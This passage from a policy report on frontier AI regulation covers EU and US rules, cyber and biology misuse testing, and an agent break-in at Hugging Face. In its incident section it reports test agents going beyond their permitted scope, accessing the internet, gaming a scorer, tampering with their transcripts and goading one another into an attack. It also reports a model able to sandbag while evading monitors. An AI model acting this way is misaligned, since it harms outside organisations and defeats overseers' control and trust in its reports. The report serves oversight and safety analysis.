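- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might change what large numbers of people believe or do by deceptive means.

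None of these requires a pool of applicants or a known purpose, so the blank fields in the three forms matter much less here. The list is also incomplete. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's own summary of the large-scale harms providers must address includes threats to fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have less guidance on what to look for.

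For each risk, the developer tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria. The tests can include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Code requires testers to try hard to bring out what the model can do. Otherwise, a developer could give a coding agent poor tools and report that it was safe because it failed to break into any systems.

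The developer sends the findings to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report before it releases the model, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The report must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, a requirement examined in GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. This description is the closest thing in the Code to an intended purpose. It might state that the model should refuse to write malicious software or should ask before deleting files. Unlike the purpose of a credit-scoring system, it doesn't identify who will be affected, but it gives testers something to compare the model's behaviour with.

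Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exemptions described in an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One applies if the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. The comparison relies on benchmark scores and features such as architecture, which a developer usually knows only for its own models, so the exemption will mostly help companies that release frequent updates. This seems reasonable for a minor update but risky after a long series of them, because small changes may add up until the latest model is very different from the last one an outsider tested.

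The other exemption in the EU's Code applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can test for biological weapons or loss of control, so this could happen often. New York is stricter about hiring tools, which are much less powerful, and bars an employer from using one until someone has audited it.

According to BCLP, providers of general-purpose models have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A provider of a high-risk credit-scoring system normally has 15 days to report an incident. A breach is also easier to notice than a biased score, so the shorter reporting periods are more likely to start on time.

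### What the Commission has done since August

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is the same as for most breaches of the high-risk rules. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €600 million.

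The AI Office sent its first information requests that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office required more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. A second set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not publicly named the developers that received this second set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models.

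Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine a provider can face for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer is the same as for breaking the underlying duties.

The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. New York's experience is a reason to be cautious about relying on complaints, but these complainants are much better informed than a job applicant who never learned that software scored her. An engineer at the developer may know that a test was skipped, and a company that integrates the model may notice that it doesn't behave as documented.

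Attention turned to agents after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including the developer platform Hugging Face, during tests in the summer. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers told it. That would go further than New York or Canada, where officials read documents that others produce.

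In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the answers arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

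### Does the AI Act cover a test?

Proceedings would have to settle whether the rules apply to a model that is still being tested. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some legal experts conclude that the incidents fall outside it. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

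This reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to leave laboratories alone while their work stays in the laboratory. But it fits poorly with Article 55, which requires a developer to assess risks in advance. On the official's account, the duty would apply to a test only after the test had gone wrong, so a developer would break no rule by running a reckless test if nothing went wrong.

Article 55 itself gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Code also extends risk assessment to a model's whole life, including the period before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the exemption is broadly worded, and a court may be reluctant to let a general phrase about development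 override it. The argument is also easier to make about a model that a company already sells in Europe than about one it has never released.

Internal use raises a related problem. A developer might give an unreleased coding agent to a thousand of its own engineers for six months. The agent does real work with access to real systems, so this is hardly a test, but the developer has not put the agent on the market either. The AI Act's recitals excuse some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves, so whether the duties apply in this case is also unsettled.

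### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

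SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law prescribes no test and sets no limit on a model's capabilities, but it requires developers to keep their own commitments, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is several hundred times larger.

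The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might meet neither condition. The EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such a case much better.

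New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish and follow a framework that also covers internal use of their models. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

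Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. An auditor can easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. Judging whether the framework was strict enough is harder, because the auditor would need a standard that the developer did not write. The value of the audits will also depend on whether auditors can examine models that only the developer's staff use, and on whether the rules on auditor independence are at least as strict as New York City's.

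Two Californian bills addressed the shortage of qualified checkers that also affects the EU's Code. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certification as a defence if someone sued over an injury. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have prescribed a test or required developers to publish their safety plans. SB 813 resembles Colorado's presumption of reasonable care and carries a similar risk that the certificate becomes more important than the precautions behind it. AB 1405's register is a more modest proposal and harder to object to.

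At the federal level there is only a voluntary, nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| | Does it prescribe a test? | Must the developer follow its own plan? | What must it publish or report? | Does it cover internal use before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Yes, but no specific one | Not in those words; it must reduce the risks | Incidents, to the AI Office | Disputed |
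| EU, Code of Practice | Yes, with outside evaluators | Yes | Framework, Model Report and incidents, to the AI Office | Yes, for risks during development |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | Framework and a report on each new model, to the public; incidents, to the state | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes | Framework, to the public; incidents, to the state | Yes |

California and New York require developers to disclose more to the public than the EU does. An outside researcher can, for example, compare a Californian developer's published framework with its later conduct. The EU gives its regulator more means to check a developer's testing, since the AI Office can ask for the test results and repeat the test.

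### Who should set the threshold?

All of these regimes let the developer decide how dangerous a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. In its framework, a company might commit to adding certain protections before it releases any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The company then decides what makes an attack serious, which tools the model gets, and how often it has to succeed. If a coding agent breaks into a test network in 3 of 20 attempts, one developer may conclude that it needs the protections, while another may call it unreliable and release it without them.

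The main reason for allowing this is that the science changes faster than legislation. New York City built its audit around an impact ratio that federal agencies had adopted in 1978, which worked tolerably because the arithmetic of selection rates does not go out of date. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack do go out of date, because models improve and the questions may leak into their training data. The EU's technical standards for high-risk systems are also a discouraging precedent, since they were late even for familiar products such as credit scores. If a statute had fixed a particular test in 2024, developers might now have to run one that gives the same result for every new model, and they would run it instead of a better one.

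Developers also know things that regulators don't, because they can inspect the model's internals and they employ many of the people who design such tests. They can change a threshold within days of discovering a new danger. If several companies publish different thresholds, a regulator can compare them and ask the company with the most lenient one to justify it.

But a company that can tighten its threshold within days can also loosen it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for tying stronger safeguards to greater capabilities, shows how this can happen. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. A rewritten version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause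 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while three less careful ones continue, the most capable models will soon come from the less careful ones, and the pause may have made everyone less safe. A company that expects to break its promise under those conditions does better to admit it in advance. Published risk reports may also be more useful to outsiders than an untested pledge.

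But the condition weakens the policy when people would most want to rely on it. In a close race, every developer is under pressure to hurry and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has one. A competitor that read the new policy could reason the same way, and each company could then cite the other as its reason for continuing.

A law that enforces only the developer's own plan does little to stop the developer from weakening it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and the state then enforces the new version. The developer could therefore replace a promise to stop with a promise to write a report, explain why, and comply as long as it wrote the report. Publication has some effect, since journalists noticed Anthropic's change at once, but the only penalty was criticism.

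The EU is in a stronger position because the Code is only one way of meeting Article 55. If a developer loosened its threshold and released a model that it had not made reasonably safe, the Commission could find that it had failed to reduce systemic risk, even if the framework permitted the release. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked similarly, by letting a court compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers. Nobody has tried this. The Commission would have to argue that a threshold was wrong, which would require scientists who understand the tests as well as the developer's do.

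A less demanding safeguard would be to regulate how thresholds change and let developers set the thresholds themselves. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to choose their metrics before they test. A similar rule for general-purpose models could let a developer tighten a threshold at any time but apply a looser one only to models that it has not yet begun to train. The developer could still respond quickly to a new danger, but it could not loosen a threshold for a model that had already crossed it. The rule would sometimes hold a company to a threshold that turned out to be too strict, costing it several months of sales on a model that was safe to release.

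## Testing for misuse

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to test whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and developers promise in their own frameworks to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Those safeguards depend on the tests detecting that capability. But misuse also depends on who uses the model, and no test before release can include the people who will later misuse it.

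### Four links between a model and a victim

For misuse to succeed, a model has to have a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, and give people more help than they would get from a search engine and a textbook. Somebody who wants to cause harm then has to use it, and the attempt has to get past the victim's defences.

| Link | What someone would have to measure | Possible before release? |
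|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model can do the task at all | Yes |
| Uplift | How much better people do with the model than without it | Yes, with volunteers, but slowly |
| Attempt | How many people try to cause harm, who they are and how long they persist | No |
| Harm | What those attempts do to real victims | No |

The risk is roughly a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it does

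Tests before release provide only indirect evidence about the middle term, because they use volunteers instead of attackers and simulated targets instead of real ones.

The substitution is less of a problem for cyberattacks, since nearly the whole attack happens on computers and a tester can build a copy of the target. Most of the work in a biological attack happens away from computers. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. She thinks testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

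Forecasters have tried to estimate the later links. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The risk would double if novices accounted for a quarter of it and their part rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2), though the forecasters may have reasoned differently. Any such estimate depends on a judgement about who attacks and why, which a laboratory trial can't provide.

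### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

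Each exercise tests a narrow skill, but a real attack on a company combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

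AISI soon tested a later checkpoint, a newer saved version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it. A regulator relying on the April result would have had out-of-date information within weeks, without any developer announcing a new model.

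AISI's testers directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated companies had no staff watching for intruders and little of the defensive software that real ones often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in, but AISI cannot say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would make the test more like a real attack but would still not measure how many criminals will attempt one.

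### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tying safeguards to capabilities, sets its Critical level for cybersecurity at well-defended systems. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
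- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to tools and networks, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions.

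The firmer result came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it found more unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and designated it the company's first Critical model.

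The expert assessments are the more persuasive evidence because the targets were real software and the answers could not have leaked. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it, but a company trying to protect its sales is unlikely to have chosen this conclusion.

Despite the designation, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had delayed parts of the development while it strengthened the safeguards. At first it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses more requests and is monitored automatically. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies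 on other safeguards, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers, to catch what the model does not refuse.

These layers also make mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through another company's software stops. Amsterdam's problem with rare cases applies here too. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are malicious, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would interrupt about 5,000 legitimate tasks, including some from people trying to fix the flaws that attackers want to use.

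### How a weak test makes a model look safe

The EU's Code requires elicitation, which is the testers' word for bringing out what a model can do. It includes writing good instructions, supplying the right tools and giving the model enough time. If testers do it badly, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

AISI's figures show how much the token budget alone can affect results. In its shorter cyber exercises, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over several years. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple software setup understate what models can do. On The Last Ones, it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could presumably get further.

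A clean test record also doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, although a single success proves that it can. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts will fail ten tests in a row about 74% of the time. If a criminal then runs it 100 times, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 95% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the first few, so it overstates the danger to a company with good defences but is a fair guide for one that isn't watching.

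A model might also hold back on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI does not claim to have seen this happen unprompted, but testers will still have to be more suspicious of a surprisingly low score from a model that can do this.

All of these errors make a model look safer than it is. Leaked test questions make it look more dangerous, which is why OpenAI built its newer set. Simulations that leave out defenders also exaggerate the danger. A tester therefore can't assume a score is a lower or upper limit on real risk without looking at how the test worked.

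### Novices in a laboratory

The best measurement of uplift so far comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

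The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be evidence that models made people worse at the tasks.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that models made no difference, because success was so rare that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. With about 77 people in each group, the smallest gap that a trial can detect four times in five is roughly

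2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 77]

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with models. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% standard for significance (1.96) with the requirement to detect the effect in 80% of trials (0.84). If p₁ is 6.6%, the formula balances when p₂ is about 22%, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. About 17 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed, and only four did.

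So if models had doubled the novices' success rate, the trial would probably have missed it. The researchers' own calculation, which is slightly more favourable, gave a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). They had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

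Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects by combining the data from all the tasks. They estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models reached the step. These analyses suggest modest help, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, and its range includes no effect.

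Models helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two could be compared. The study was small, and only ten people did the written problems, but even the bottom of its range is higher than any effect that was likely given the laboratory trial's results.

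### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the difference is that laboratory work needs manual skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, better models won't help novices much, and tests of knowledge will keep exaggerating the risk.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens that conclusion by reanalysing the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 people with models had chosen suitable materials and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. The notebooks showed that many had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those succeeded. Many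 of the others had followed incorrect advice from a model on a step that involved no manual work.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the reassuring result from 2025 applies to models the companies have since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

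Poor elicitation probably lowered the results too. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. But people who used models more in the laboratory trial did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so extra practice may not have been enough.

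The volunteers also had some advantages over attackers and some disadvantages. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which an attacker would find difficult. But they had to stop after eight weeks and had no strong reason to persist.

### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which reflects a general change in what tests can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an explanation by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial. Companies used to give their models biology questions that experts could answer. If a model did worse than the experts, the company could be fairly confident in ruling out the risk, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide someone through the work.

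Models now beat experts on most of these tests, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, just as passing a written driving test does not show that someone can drive. A company whose model scores high on every available test therefore still does not know whether the model is dangerous or safe.

A trial with people could narrow the uncertainty, but not in time for a release. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, after four people had spent more than a year on it, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A large developer could afford the $1.9 million it cost, but METR sees skilled staff as the scarcer resource. The post suggests running trials perhaps twice a year, with several models at a time, and using the results to check the quicker tests in between. It says this works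 only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening a model's safeguards later.

The argument for acting when a company "cannot rule out" a danger is that it would otherwise have to wait for proof that the ingredients of a catastrophe are present. OpenAI's August controls caused it some delay, and the September findings showed they were justified. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a danger will be late.

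A finding that tests cannot rule out danger becomes less informative each time a company uses it. If no test can rule out danger for any new model, every new model gets the same label, and the label no longer helps anyone decide which models need more attention. Cautious models also refuse legitimate questions from biologists and security workers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could resolve the doubt within a month by letting experts try the model on real software in isolation. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test with a pathogen, and trials of whether models help teams of experts, who might be more dangerous than novices, are even harder to design. Uncertainty about biology is therefore likely to last much longer. A company could make its finding more useful by stating which result would have ruled out the danger and whether anyone is running a test that could produce it.

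### The campaign that monitoring caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group breaking into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Over ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

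Tests before release had given some warning. Anthropic says in its shorter announcement that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had expected attackers to use them. But the evaluations could not show who would attack, when, or which companies they would target. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the group either, because each task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and a tester checking answers one at a time would have had little chance of seeing it.

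This is strong evidence that developers should monitor how people use their models, but Anthropic detected the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also saw only what happened on its own service, and the group could have used other companies' models. The public account comes entirely from Anthropic, which gives the date of detection but not the date the campaign began. The time between the two would be a good measure of how well the monitoring worked.

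A company also cannot count the misuse it fails to notice. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its cyber rules. Those accounts could be nearly all of the serious cases or a small share of them. New York's regulators had a similar problem with employers that posted no audit.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) suggests that stopping one group did little to stop the practice. The way of working that the company described in 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. The only misuse involving Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. The company credits the safeguards on these models for the lack of malicious cyber activity. That may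 be correct, but attackers might also have found the cheaper models good enough, or have used the better ones undetected.

Monitoring probably detects cyberattacks better than biological attacks. An AI-run intrusion sends thousands of requests through the developer's computers, often several per second at its peak. Someone planning a biological attack might ask a few dozen questions over several months and do the rest in a laboratory that the developer can't see. Many of those questions could also come from a student. Checks on synthetic DNA orders, which RAND includes in its proposed defences, could catch that person later.

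Developers cannot monitor open-weight models once people have downloaded them to their own computers. Guerra's team found that several of these models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. The developer can't tighten the safeguards later either, so these models fail the condition METR attaches to its proposal. Testing before release is the developer's last opportunity to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, so a "cannot rule out" result ought to count for more than it does for a model the company can still restrict.

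## Loss of control and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended, as well as harm through deliberate misuse. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for developers, although no one had told them to.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a specified weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

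The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report also describes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

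### Ten weeks of warnings

The table combines the two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw such access and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
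| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software service | OpenAI found that agents had administrator access to the service and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Still active inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
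| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert |
| 20 July | None known after the shutdown | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked the test |

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

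Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026) and concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. But it did not know whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

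Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems led the company to its own agents. Staff connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company would probably have taken longer to identify them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several chances to stop the agents before the break-in. In May one team saw the messages and the internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A legal duty to monitor agents would not have changed this by itself, because the monitoring tools raised alerts in June and early July. Staff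 also needed a rule about when to stop a test.

### What the agents seemed to be after

Hugging Face and OpenAI both say that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, not to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was exploring, somewhat cautiously, what it could do.

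Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent given an impossible task could only give up or cheat, and these agents rarely gave up.

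The two investigations differ on what kind of cheating led the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Their explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read a paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the specified weakness. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

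The agents' goal affects how to design a safer test. If they had been trying to get the answers, the tester could hide the answers better. Agents trying to satisfy a scorer may be less dangerous if they can get credit for reporting that a task is broken. Clear instructions to use only the specified weakness were not enough in this case.

Some agents refused. One described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and left. Another stopped because it recognised that its task did not extend to Hugging Face, but continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A test of one agent working alone could have recorded the second agent's hesitation as evidence of good behaviour, and would have missed how easily another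 agent overcame it.

The transcripts of the test were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. The researchers found only small trials of this technique, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but it made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

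### Too early for a release assessment

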